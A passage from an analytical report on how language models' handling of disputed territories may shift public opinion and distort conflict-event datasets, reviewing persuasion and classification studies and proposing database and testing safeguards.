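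*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) partly tests whether people give AI special credit. The researchers showed about 1,600 Americans a message written by a model in favour of a policy. They told some readers that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some nothing. The messages moved support by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. If readers considered AI uniquely impartial, the AI label should have made the message more persuasive than the expert label did. However, the messages openly argued for a policy, so readers had little reason to consider any author neutral, and a short factual answer might get more credit.

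### What persuasion trials have found

The third premise has the strongest evidence, though all of it concerns other subjects. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a political or social question online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and party, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more were 81% higher than against a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as people. (An 81% rise in odds is smaller than it sounds. If the chance was 30% with a human, it would be about 44% with GPT-4.)

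*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger trials, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring its arguments to the individual added little. The models persuaded mainly by producing a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

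The study also found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a single written message, so a single answer about a territorial claim should persuade people less than a long exchange. Between a third and two-fifths of the effect remained a month later, so at least some of the change was more than politeness towards the questioner.

People's existing commitments make a large difference to how much a model can persuade them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for a candidate before national elections. In the United States, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points. The models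 were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts, which suggests that a bare country label would persuade people less than an argument about history or law.

All these trials tested deliberate persuasion. A chatbot that writes "Simferopol, Russia" in a travel plan makes no argument, so experiments with hidden slants are a closer match. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had about 300 Americans discuss political topics with a model that leaned left, leaned right or did neither, without telling them which. Participants who used a slanted model shifted their opinions and decisions towards its side, even when they belonged to the opposite party. The researchers chose obscure topics, such as an old law on wildlife trade, on which few people would have firm views. Many territorial disputes are just as obscure to people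 who live far away.

A slant can also influence users through words they adopt as their own. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write about a public issue with software that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' views moved towards it. Most of them did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not help. The suggestions changed views more than the same points shown as a list. This is probably the nearest existing experiment to a model that completes an address, but the suggestions contained opinions.

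### State media and foreign readers

A different kind of experiment tests the material that language models learn from. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the “China Model” Is Superior*, Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025) showed people in 19 countries messages from the Chinese and American governments. The Chinese messages strengthened the impression that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. On average, viewers went from slightly preferring the American political and economic model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* cites the experiment as evidence that state media can change how foreigners see a government's legitimacy.

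That doesn't mean foreigners would also accept the government's borders. The viewers also saw the messages directly, while a chatbot's user gets whatever remains of them after training on a huge amount of other text. Waight and colleagues showed that state-scripted news can change a model's answers, and Mattingly and colleagues showed that state messages can change people's opinions. No experiment has yet followed one message through both steps.

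### A claim that the reader does not notice

Research on memory provides the main reason to think that a label could influence people without an argument. In 1975 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed 150 students a short film of a car on a country road. She asked half of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of that half said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the students whose question had not mentioned a barn.

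The question presupposed that there was a barn, just as "Simferopol, Russia" presupposes that the city is in Russia, and in both cases the reader's attention is on something else. But the students were trying to recall a film they had seen once, and nobody had given them a reason to doubt the barn. Someone who knows about the war in Ukraine will probably notice "Russia" after "Simferopol", and may think less of the chatbot for it. The effect should therefore be strongest for readers who have never heard of the dispute, and many people haven't heard of the disputes over Transnistria or the islands in the Yalu River.

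A reader who accepts a label may learn from it only who controls a place. A traveller who learns that Russian officials check passports in Simferopol has learned something true and useful. The label affects perceived legitimacy only if the traveller also comes to think that Russia ought to be there. A survey that asks only "Which country is Simferopol in?" could not distinguish the belief that Russia controls the city from the belief that it should.

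### Do changed beliefs matter to a dispute?

The fourth premise is plausible but hard to test. Governments pay attention to what voters think about territory. *Historical Ownership and Territorial Disputes* (Fang and Li, 2020) used a survey experiment in China to show that people are more likely to see a territory as indivisible if they believe it once belonged to their country. Leaders may find it harder to compromise in a dispute when their public holds this belief. In countries outside a dispute, public opinion can affect sanctions, aid or a vote at the UN.

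The correlations in Chupilkin's audit cannot show that chatbots have such an effect, because public opinion and government policy could easily have shaped the text the models learned from. The public opinion figures also come from a spring 2024 survey, more than two years before the models gave their answers. The paper leaves it to future studies with people to test whether the answers change beliefs about the war.

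The average effect on a population is likely to be small. Suppose 10% of people use a chatbot for news, one in twenty of those sees a slanted answer about a particular territory, and the answer moves them two points on a 100-point scale. The population average then moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.01 points. The one-in-twenty and two-point figures are invented, but they would have to be many times larger before a national survey could detect the change. People also keep hearing about territories from newspapers, schools and relatives, and those in Kyiv or Moscow have heard far more about Crimea than a chatbot will tell them.

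The effect could be larger than average in some groups. A person who asks about an unfamiliar dispute may see no other source that year, and a label that appears in every map, form and itinerary has many more chances to influence people than an argument they read once. If a diplomat, teacher or journalist repeats a model's wording, hundreds of people may see it without using a chatbot. On present evidence, it is most reasonable to expect a very small effect on well-known disputes such as Crimea and a possibly noticeable one on obscure disputes among people with no stake in them.

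### The missing trial

A useful trial would use a real chatbot answer to an ordinary request, such as planning a three-day trip to a disputed town. Researchers could randomly give participants one of four versions. One would put the town in country A, one would put it in country B, and one would name no country. The fourth would add an explicit argument for A's claim, to compare the effect of a label with that of open persuasion. Researchers would present the text to half of each group as a chatbot's answer and to the other half as an encyclopedia entry, to test whether a chatbot carries more authority.

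The territory should vary too. An invented island would test the wording's effect when nobody has a prior opinion, Crimea would test it when many people do, and a real but little-known dispute would fall in between. Participants should come from both claimant countries and from several others. Some should see one answer and others a dozen over several weeks, since a single answer doesn't represent regular use well.

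Afterwards the researchers should ask participants separate questions about who governs the place, who has the legal right to it and who ought to have it. They should also set a practical task, such as filling in the country on a delivery form, because people may copy a label that they would reject if asked about it. A second survey a month later would show whether any change lasted. All participants, including those who saw no label, should then get an accurate account of the dispute.

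The trial would have to be large. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, detecting a two-point difference between two groups takes about 16 × 30² ÷ 2² = 3,600 people in each (for the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level). Detecting a one-point difference takes four times as many. Testing whether the chatbot label adds two points to the effect of the wording would take roughly 7,200 people in each of four groups, because this compares two differences, each with its own random error. The total for one territory would be about 28,800 people, fewer than half as many as Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

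## How model errors enter conflict records

Governments, aid agencies and researchers count violence by country, so a wrong country label in a database can change their totals even if it doesn't change anyone's view of who owns the territory.

### What conflict monitors do

The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) records the type, date, place and participants of political violence and protests in every country and territory. According to ACLED (2023), its trained researchers collect information from sources in over 75 languages and publish new data every week, after several stages of internal review. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), in Sweden, counts deaths in organised violence and has records going back to 1989.

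Software has coded events since the 1990s. The Kansas Event Data System, an early example, searched news reports for an actor, an action and a target. Such systems relied on dictionaries that people had to keep up to date, while a language model can interpret wording that no dictionary lists.

It is unclear how much of today's conflict data has passed through a language model. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, writes that humanitarian systems increasingly rely on such models for early warning, displacement forecasting and resource allocation. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, more cautiously describe growing interest and exploration.

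### An explosion at Dzhankoi

Dzhankoi is a railway town in northern Crimea. Suppose a local news site publishes this invented report on Tuesday 3 March 2026:

> Two people died this morning when a drone exploded at the railway station in Dzhankoi, Republic of Crimea. Authorities blamed separatists working for Kyiv.

An analyst asks a model to turn it into an event record, and the model returns this:

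| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Place | Dzhankoi, Republic of Crimea |
| Country | Russia |
| Actor | Separatists |
| Target | Civilians (Russia) |
| Event type | Explosions/Remote violence |
| Deaths | 2 |
| Summary | Separatists attacked the railway station at Dzhankoi, Russia, killing two civilians, authorities said. |

The problem began when the analyst collected only one report. A Ukrainian site might have described a strike on a Russian ammunition train in "occupied Dzhankoi", and adding that text would at least have put conflicting accounts in the model's input. A second report is harder to find for places that reporters cannot easily reach, and Nemkova notes that ACLED records fewer of the events that happen there.

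The next step is to record where the event happened. Dzhankoi's coordinates, about 45.7°N, 34.4°E, are the same regardless of who owns it, but the record also needs a region name. The model copied "Republic of Crimea", the Russian administration's name for the region, from the report. Software that looks up the region and country from the coordinates could have given a similar result if the borders in its map file are based on who controls the territory.

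The report doesn't name a country. The model added "Russia", either because the region's name suggested it or because the two often appear together in its training text. The form allows only one country, so the model could not enter "claimed by Ukraine, controlled by Russia".

How a record labels the people involved depends on which country it assigns the place to. A separatist wants to leave a state, so someone who wants Crimea to return to Ukraine is a separatist only if Crimea is part of Russia. "Authorities" also presupposes a country when the reader can't tell whose authorities they are. ACLED has a category called "External/Other Forces" for soldiers operating outside their own country. Russian troops at the station in Dzhankoi belong in that category if the record puts the town in Ukraine, but if it puts the town in Russia, they count as the state's own forces and any Ukrainian troops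 count as external.

The event type is probably right, because a drone explosion is remote violence in any country. Ground fighting would be harder to classify. According to GDELT Cloud, a data vendor that documents these event types, a battle can end with no confirmed change of control, with state forces retaking an area, or with a non-state group capturing one. If Ukrainian soldiers took the station, the label "Government regains territory" would fit only if the record placed Crimea in Ukraine rather than Russia.

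The dataset will add these two deaths to Russia's total, although a death count doesn't indicate who owns the territory. The model also changed "two people" to "two civilians", though the report did not say they were civilians. Models can invent harm as well as reclassify it. The title of *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) describes a case in which mentioning a place was enough to cause this.

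The summary keeps all these choices. It omits the drone and Kyiv's alleged part in the attack, and makes the authorities' accusation the main statement. Later users may see only this sentence, not the original report.

As with maps, a model could produce this record even if it answered "Ukraine" when asked who owns Crimea. "Russia" is the right entry if the dataset defines the field as the country in control, and an error if it defines the field differently. Without a written definition, nobody can tell whether it is an error.

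### How existing datasets file disputed places

People who build conflict datasets by hand face the same choices and make them differently. UCDP records deaths in Gaza and the West Bank under Israel, according to *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*. Nemkova, who used ACLED's monthly counts for each country, lists Israel and Palestine separately. The same death in Gaza can therefore raise Israel's total in one dataset and Palestine's in the other, though neither count is a mistake.

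A country field can include places that are not sovereign states. ACLED's *Country/time-period coverage* lists Aruba, the British Virgin Islands and Antarctica in its "Country" column. Aruba belongs to the Kingdom of the Netherlands, and Antarctica has no government. The column divides the world into units for counting, but someone who downloads the file without its documentation may easily mistake it for a list of sovereign states.

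ACLED writes in its guide to Ukraine that Russia used the protests of 2013–14 as a pretext to "annex Crimea", and treats the peninsula as part of the background to a war in Ukraine, which is compatible with the General Assembly's position. GeoEPR, a dataset that maps where ethnic groups live, has listed areas in Crimea under Russia since 2014. Someone who combined it with ACLED and UCDP records on a map of Ukraine manually reassigned those areas to Ukraine.

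Experts' wording also changes over time. An older ACLED note on Ukraine refers to the government in "Kiev" and to leaders of the "separatist movements", while the newer guide uses "Kyiv" and "Russian-led separatists". The older phrase could describe a purely domestic uprising because it doesn't mention Russia. A model trained on both versions cannot determine which one an analyst wants unless the analyst specifies it.

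### Six models and two conflicts in West Africa

In the most detailed test of this kind of work, models classified events by type, not by country. Muki and Owolabi took 1,000 ACLED records each from Nigeria and Cameroon for 2020–2024, with equal numbers of events involving state and non-state actors. Nigeria has fought the Islamist group Boko Haram since 2009, and separatists in Cameroon's English-speaking regions have fought the government since a crisis that began in 2016. The models read ACLED's short description of each event and chose one of six types: battles, violence against civilians, explosions, protests, riots or strategic developments.

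Four of the models were small and general-purpose, with three to seven billion parameters. The researchers made the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, by training existing models further on 81,104 African events that ACLED had coded.

In the table, the last two columns cover Cameroon, where the sample had 339 battles and 362 cases of violence against civilians.

| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon | Battles labelled as violence against civilians | Violence against civilians labelled as battles |
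|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 61.8% | 62 (18.29%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | 68.8% | 35 (10.32%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | 69.9% | 16 (4.72%) | 6 (1.66%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% | 66.2% | 14 (4.13%) | 6 (1.66%) |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | 94.3% | 2 (0.59%) | 1 (0.28%) |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | 96.4% | 1 (0.29%) | 3 (0.83%) |

Gemma misclassified 62 battles as attacks on civilians and never made the opposite error. In Nigeria, it misclassified 11.25% of battles this way, again with no errors in the other direction. Because these errors do not cancel out, an analyst who used Gemma would report too many attacks on civilians however large the dataset.

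Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably reduce errors. Gemma's error rate on Cameroonian battles fell to 6.5% with three examples but rose again to 10% with five. OLMo's was 4.1% with no examples, 3.2% with three and 11.2% with five. The further training worked far better. However, the study counts ACLED's labels as correct, so the training taught the two adapted models to agree with ACLED, including on any labels its coders got wrong.

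### Did the adapted models favour the state?

According to the paper's abstract, the adapted models still "legitimized" state actors in Nigeria 36.5% more often than non-state actors "in identical tactical contexts". The detailed results instead show gaps of 30.7 percentage points for AfroConfliBERT and 31.7 for AfroConfliLLAMA, and the paper's conclusion also gives 31.7. The closest result to the abstract's figure is 36.4 points, for the unadapted Llama.

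The contexts also differed. The measure compares how often the model labels events with state actors and events with non-state actors as violence against civilians, but it does not account for how ACLED's coders labeled those events. If soldiers in the sample attacked civilians less often than insurgents did, even a perfect model would show a gap.

AfroConfliBERT disagreed with ACLED on 28 of its 1,000 Nigerian events. With 500 events in each group, 28 errors can change the 30.7-point gap by at most 28 ÷ 500 = 5.6 points. At least 25 points must therefore be present in ACLED's own labels, and may reflect what happened in Nigeria or how reporters and coders described it.

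A better test is to take only the events that ACLED classed as violence against civilians and measure what share each model recognised. In Nigeria, Mistral's share was 22.5 percentage points lower when the attacker was a state actor. The gap was 6.6 points for AfroConfliLLAMA and 4 points for AfroConfliBERT, though the latter could be due to chance. In Cameroon, OLMo recognised violence by the state better than violence by others, and AfroConfliBERT more often mislabelled other events as violence against civilians when the actor was the state. Some models therefore missed more violence by the state, but this was not true of every model or in both countries.

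### Changes of wording

Muki and Owolabi also edited the descriptions to see which changes would alter a model's label. Adding "violating human rights" to descriptions of Cameroonian events had the largest effect, changing the label in four of six cases (66.7%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 96%). Trivial edits, such as replacing Monday with Tuesday, changed 12.2% of labels.

The effects in Nigeria are smaller but better supported. Adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of labels and adding "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, each tested on 114 cases, compared with 4.4% for trivial edits. Neither phrase had a clear effect in Cameroon, where no edit changed any of AfroConfliBERT's labels.

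The researchers treat such phrases as framing that doesn't change the facts. This is debatable for "violating human rights", since an allegation of abuse is some evidence that the victims were civilians, and a careful human coder might also reconsider the label. But a coder would normally want to know who made the allegation. The four general-purpose models' explanations for changed labels mentioned the added words in only 8–18% of cases, so a model's explanation is a poor guide to what influenced its label.

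### "Legitimation" of violence and of territory

In this study, a model "legitimises" violence when it labels an attack on civilians as a battle. The researchers base the distinction on the law of war, which allows attacks on combatants and forbids attacks on civilians. Legitimation is therefore separate from title to land, because an army can fight a lawful battle over territory that its government has no right to hold. None of the models had to fill in a country, so the 18.29% and the 66.7% are not estimates of how often a model would put Dzhankoi in the wrong one.

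The results show that a model can take its label from a loaded phrase in the source, which is how "Republic of Crimea" entered the Dzhankoi record. But in Cameroon, swapping one actor's name for another changed at most 13.3% of any model's labels, no more than trivial edits could explain. Wording about who governs a place may therefore affect the event type less than wording about how someone behaved.

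Territorial claims can also affect conflict records more directly, through the definition of a state actor. Muki and Owolabi define state actors as agents of a recognised government. This definition is easy to apply to the Nigerian army but not to the police in Dzhankoi, who answer to a recognised government that most states do not accept as the rightful authority there. If a model is lenient towards state actors, as Mistral was in Nigeria, the country it assigns a disputed place to could determine which side benefits from that leniency.

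The models in this study are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and today's leading ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But conflict monitors with small budgets or confidential reports may still prefer models they can run on their own machines. In Cameroon, people would have had to check the 47% or so of events where a general-purpose model was least confident for its answers on the rest to be over 80% accurate.

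### Death counts in two languages

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked an older version of ChatGPT how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and in Turkish and Kurdish about the conflict between Turkey and Kurdish groups. ChatGPT gave lower estimates in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked.

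Readers are less likely to suspect bias in a death toll than in a border, because a death toll seems more like a fact. Two analysts who ask a model the same question in different languages could get different numbers and record them in good faith. The average of those numbers would be no more reliable than the text the model learned from in each language.

The test, in which ChatGPT had to recall figures from its training, applies to some uses of a model more than others. In the Dzhankoi example, the model only has to copy the number from the report, so the language of the question has much less room to affect the answer. That risk returns when an analyst asks for something that no single report contains, such as the number of people killed in Dzhankoi since 2022.

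### Forecasts from a country's name

Event records also feed forecasts, which aid agencies can use to decide where to send supplies. Nemkova asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whether deaths in a country would rise above 130% of their recent level over the next 30 days. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries, and deaths rose that far in 132 of them.

In the first version, the models received only the country's name and the dates. In the second, they also received ACLED's event counts for the previous three months. For comparison, Nemkova trained a simple statistical model on eleven features of recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether that number was increasing. The features did not identify the country.

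The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that were right, with recall, the share of real escalations that the forecaster caught: F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A forecaster that always answers yes catches every escalation, so its recall is 1, but only 132 of its 660 alarms are right, so its precision is 0.2. Its F1 score is therefore 2 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.333.

| Forecaster | F1 |
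|---|---|
| Statistical model, no country name | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3, name and dates | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, name and dates | 0.333 |
| Always yes | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3, with event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.168 |

Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news per violent event, among them Myanmar, Somalia and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalations in the 120 cases from the four countries with the most news per event (Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland), so it missed all five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting.

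The first version of the test could hardly have shown anything else, because the models had only a country's name and a date. The second version is more informative because it gave them recent counts. With these, both models did worse overall, although they improved slightly on the four heavily covered countries. The comparison with the statistical model is uneven, because that model received detailed figures on deaths over the previous 30 days, while the language models received a three-month trend in the number of events, which is a less direct guide to a rise in deaths. The results are good evidence that these two models used the counts badly, but weaker evidence that they would have ignored better counts.

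In an earlier experiment, described in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 summaries of recent news and weekly death counts, with mixed results. Its average error in forecasting monthly deaths fell from 176 to 97 for Iran but rose from 326 to 363 for Somalia. The published tables seem to contain copying mistakes. GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are identical to four decimal places with and without the extra material, though the text reports that one improved, and a set of Llama 2's scores for Israel is identical to GPT-4's.

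The country field determines which country's total an event counts toward. If a model forecasts from a country's name, the field also determines which country's reputation the model applies. GPT-4o never predicted an escalation for Israel, but it did so in roughly 39% of cases for the middle group of countries, which included Palestine. A forecast for Gaza could therefore depend on whether the analyst filed the territory under Israel, as UCDP does, or under Palestine.

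Suppose a region of Russia usually has ten violent deaths a month and has twelve this month, which is 120% of the usual level and below Nemkova's threshold. Two deaths misfiled from Dzhankoi would bring the total to fourteen, or 140%, and the record would show an escalation that did not happen. Their absence would make no visible difference to Ukraine's total, since ACLED has recorded more than 266,000 events there since 2020.

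### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

A human analyst has to check a model's output to catch its mistakes. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026, CNN) describes a case in which the check came very late. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

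*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying evidence and called off the operation.

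The account rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. In one source's judgement, the report "almost started a war". The case involved no territorial claim, but it is relevant because a model's guess was passed along by several people and ended up looking like an established fact.

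Muki and Owolabi warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence, could lead conflict analysts to follow a model even when local reporting contradicts it. However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), whom they cite, ran experiments in the Netherlands and did not find that people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert.

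Automation bias may explain only part of the incident with the ship. The analyst evidently trusted the chatbot, but the people who prepared to board the ship saw what looked like an ordinary report and may not have known that a chatbot was involved. If so, they were trusting a familiar format and the colleagues they assumed had done the work.

A conflict dataset carries the same risk, but less noticeably. A row that a model filled in looks the same as one that a trained researcher filled in after reading six sources. Someone who sees "Russia" beside Dzhankoi will probably assume that a person chose it for a reason.

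### From a wrong field to the next model

An error like the one at Dzhankoi could in principle spread to later models. A model records the wrong country, the record enters a dataset, people use the dataset for maps and reports, a web crawler collects them, and a later model learns from them. Nobody appears to have observed this whole sequence for a territorial claim, but there is evidence for some of the steps.

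Researchers have shown that models misclassify events, and models plausibly also put some events in the wrong country, but how often they do so has not been measured. Whether such an error would reach a published dataset depends on how entries are reviewed. ACLED checks entries in several stages, which should stop many errors, but a small organisation that sends a model's output straight to a spreadsheet has no review to catch them.

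It is well established that a dataset's entries carry over into other people's work. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* assigned locations in Gaza and the West Bank to Israel because UCDP records them that way. The study is about disasters and did not need to take a position on Palestine, but it adopted UCDP's country field along with the death counts. The paper disclosed this, and the assignment reflects UCDP's policy, not an error. A mistaken entry would spread the same way, probably without a note. Users can also stop an entry from spreading if they know what to look for, as one person did by moving GeoEPR's Crimean areas back to Ukraine.

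AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA learned directly from ACLED's records, without a web crawler in between. This made them much more accurate, but it also means that any systematic fault in those records would have become part of both models. They could then have reproduced the fault in thousands of new records. Checking the new records against the old ones would not reveal it, because the two would be consistent.

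A single misfiled explosion would almost certainly have little effect on a dataset with many other events. The danger comes from repeated errors, such as a default that assigns every event in Crimea to Russia, or one that assigns them all to Ukraine in a dataset meant to record control. To find out whether a later model has already been trained on such an error, researchers would need to know which fields in the dataset a model filled in, which version of the model did so, and whether the dataset was in the later model's training text.

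## Safeguards for conflict monitoring

Conflict monitors can guard against territorial errors when they design a database, look up a place, choose sources, test a model, check its output or change the model. Researchers have tested a few of these safeguards on territorial disputes. Most of the others are proposals or are borrowed from mapmaking, and no published test appears to cover the country field of an event record.

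### Separate fields for place, control and status

The Dzhankoi record went wrong largely because its form had one space for the country. A better form separates the location from who controls it, who has the legal right to it and who claims it. Here is the same invented report in that form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Place | Dzhankoi (from Ukrainian), Dzhankoy (from Russian) |
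| Coordinates | 45.712°N, 34.393°E (town, not station) |
| Region code | UA01, in the UN humanitarian list |
| De facto control | Russia, as of 3 March 2026 |
| De jure status | Part of Ukraine, according to the UN General Assembly (resolution 68/262, 27 March 2014) |
| Claimants | Ukraine, Russia |
| Event type | Explosions/Remote violence |
| Actor | Unknown |
| Accusation | Unnamed "authorities" blamed "separatists working for Kyiv" |
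| Deaths | 2 (civilian or military: unknown) |
| Region name in source | "Republic of Crimea" |
| Sources | One local news site; no Ukrainian report found |
| Summary | A drone exploded at the railway station in Dzhankoi, killing two people, according to a local news site. Unnamed authorities blamed "separatists working for Kyiv". |

The spellings and coordinates come from a list of Crimean districts that the UK government (2022) published. The summary now includes the drone again, no longer states the accusation as fact, and no longer describes the two dead as civilians by default.

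Anyone who wants national totals now has to choose which field to count by. The two deaths count toward Russia's total if the field is control, and toward Ukraine's if it is the General Assembly's position. A monitor can publish both totals, but adding them together would count the same deaths twice.

Beverley and Limbaugh offer a formal version of the status field, built on two rules:

- If a state is sovereign, at least one state recognises its sovereignty.
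- If a state recognises another's sovereignty, it has publicly documented and declared this.

A database that marks Taiwan as sovereign must also record who recognizes it as sovereign and the statement that supports this. If the only statement is Taiwan's own, users can see how little support the entry has. The database's maintainer still decides whether to mark Taiwan as sovereign.

The rules need adapting before a conflict monitor can use them. They cover whole states, but an entry on Crimea would be about part of one. They also require the recogniser to be a state, so someone has to classify Taiwan as a state before recording that it recognises itself. Beverley and Limbaugh call their work a first step and illustrate it with a toy example rather than testing it on real data.

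Overture Maps, an open collection of map data, shows that recording competing territorial claims in a database is practical. According to its documentation, *Division*, a place can belong to several parent territories, and each disputed version can list who accepts it and who disputes it. To draw a map from India's perspective, a program starts with the undisputed places, adds the versions India accepts, and then adds those India doesn't explicitly dispute.

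Yet every place in Overture's data also has a single country code and a default parent, which Overture chooses "somewhat arbitrarily" when there is no default perspective. A program that reads only those two fields gets one side's claim. Natural Earth's viewpoint files have the same weakness, since few people look beyond the default.

The UN uses disclaimers to separate its labels from its legal opinions. The United Nations' *Guidelines for the Publication of Maps* (1997) tell staff to put a disclaimer on every map the Secretariat issues. The longer version states that the UN is expressing no opinion on the legal status of a territory, its authorities or its frontiers. The United Nations' *BNDA terms of use* attach the same wording to downloadable boundary data. Disclaimers are easy to add, but they are lost when someone copies a row into a spreadsheet or a crawler collects a table without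 its terms. If the table has a field for each territory's status, that field is copied with the row unless the user deletes it.

The extra fields take work to maintain. Someone has to keep the control field current and preserve the old entries, so that an event from 2013 isn't labeled with whoever controls the area in 2026. Some file formats can't hold competing claims. Adaptation Atlas' *Boundary Datasets* explains that overlapping boundaries don't fit in a raster, a grid in which each cell has one value, so the raster files omit disputes.

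### Reference lists instead of the model's choice

Even a well-designed form fails if the model fills in the control and status fields from memory. A safer system has the model copy only the place name from the report. An ordinary program then looks up the name in a fixed list and fills in the code, coordinates, control and status. If it finds no match, or two places with the same name, it passes the report to a person. Once the program has identified the place, it fills in the same entries whether the report was in Russian or Ukrainian.

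Suitable lists already exist. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, distributes boundaries with place names and unique place codes called P-codes. According to *Administrative Boundaries (COD-AB)*, the information-management working group for each country or region adopts them as its standard. AmeriGEOSS's *Ukraine* describes the Ukrainian list, in which Crimea has the code UA01 and the city of Sevastopol has UA85.

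A list also reflects a point of view. OCHA (2025) names Kartographia, a Ukrainian state enterprise, as the creator of the Ukrainian boundaries. According to the AmeriGEOSS page, 31 small areas in Sevastopol have codes that don't fit the city's, and a correction will follow "once the government has regained control of the Crimean Peninsula". The list follows Ukraine's legal structure, so it is a good source for the status field but a bad one for the control field.

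Other lists make other choices:

- William & Mary geoLab's *Comprehensive Global Administrative Zones (CGAZ)* fills disputed areas according to US State Department definitions. The State Department also supplied the faulty line that Google published on the San Juan River.
- The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, processed its country boundaries against a UN map from 2018.
- The World Bank (2025) keeps a separate layer for areas whose legal status is not determined.
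- ACLED gives Taiwan its own entry in its country list, while UN terminology places it under China.

Two monitors with different lists will publish different totals. A reader can find out why, but this is harder when a model chose each entry.

Nobody seems to have measured how many territorial errors place lists prevent in a model-based system, so the case for them rests on how lookups work. Lists also change the pattern of errors, because one wrong row mislabels every event in that town, although correcting the row fixes them all. They don't help with wording such as "separatists".

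### Rules for sources

Monitors should look for reports from every claimant's side, label state media, and attribute each statement about a territory's status. For Dzhankoi, this means searching in Ukrainian as well as Russian and recording when a search finds nothing. Readers can then tell whether an event was reported by a single source or by both sides.

A program can attach the labels using the dataset behind *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, which includes the web addresses of state outlets and their State Media Monitor grades. An outlet's grade can change, so the label should show the grade it had when the article was published. State Media Monitor's website gives each outlet's grades for the three previous years, which covers recent events but not the start of the war in Donbas.

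Labeling sources by web address misses copies of their text on unofficial sites, so five websites that carry the same sentences should count as one source. A "controlled" label does not establish whether a source's claims are true.

Attribution makes an implicit claim explicit. For example, "Dzhankoi, Republic of Crimea" becomes "Dzhankoi, in what the Russian administration calls the Republic of Crimea". The longer phrase is clumsy, so a database can keep the source's wording in a separate field and use a plain place name in the summary.

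The retrieval experiments that pooled every claimant's state media tested part of this on territorial disputes, with mixed results. They did not test whether labels or attribution rules improve an answer. Source rules also need translators, and they can't produce a second account of an event that only one side could report.

### Tests before use

Muki and Owolabi want developers to test every conflict-monitoring model against changes of wording before anyone uses it. A version of this for disputed territory could run as follows:

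1. Choose several hundred past reports from disputed areas for which people have already agreed on the correct records.
2. Have translators put each report into every claimant's language without changing the facts.
3. Make copies in which only the names differ, such as "Autonomous Republic of Crimea" in place of "Republic of Crimea".
4. Run every version with the exact instructions the analysts will use, because assigning a national role, for example, can change a model's answers about territory.
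5. Run one version twice, to see how much the model varies by chance.
6. Compare the records field by field against limits set beforehand.

Suppose a monitor tests a model on 300 reports, each in Russian and Ukrainian, and the model names a different kind of actor in the two versions of 12 reports, or 4%. Running the Russian versions twice produces 3 differences, or 1%. Changing the language therefore adds about 3 percentage points, so the model fails if the agreed limit was 2 points.

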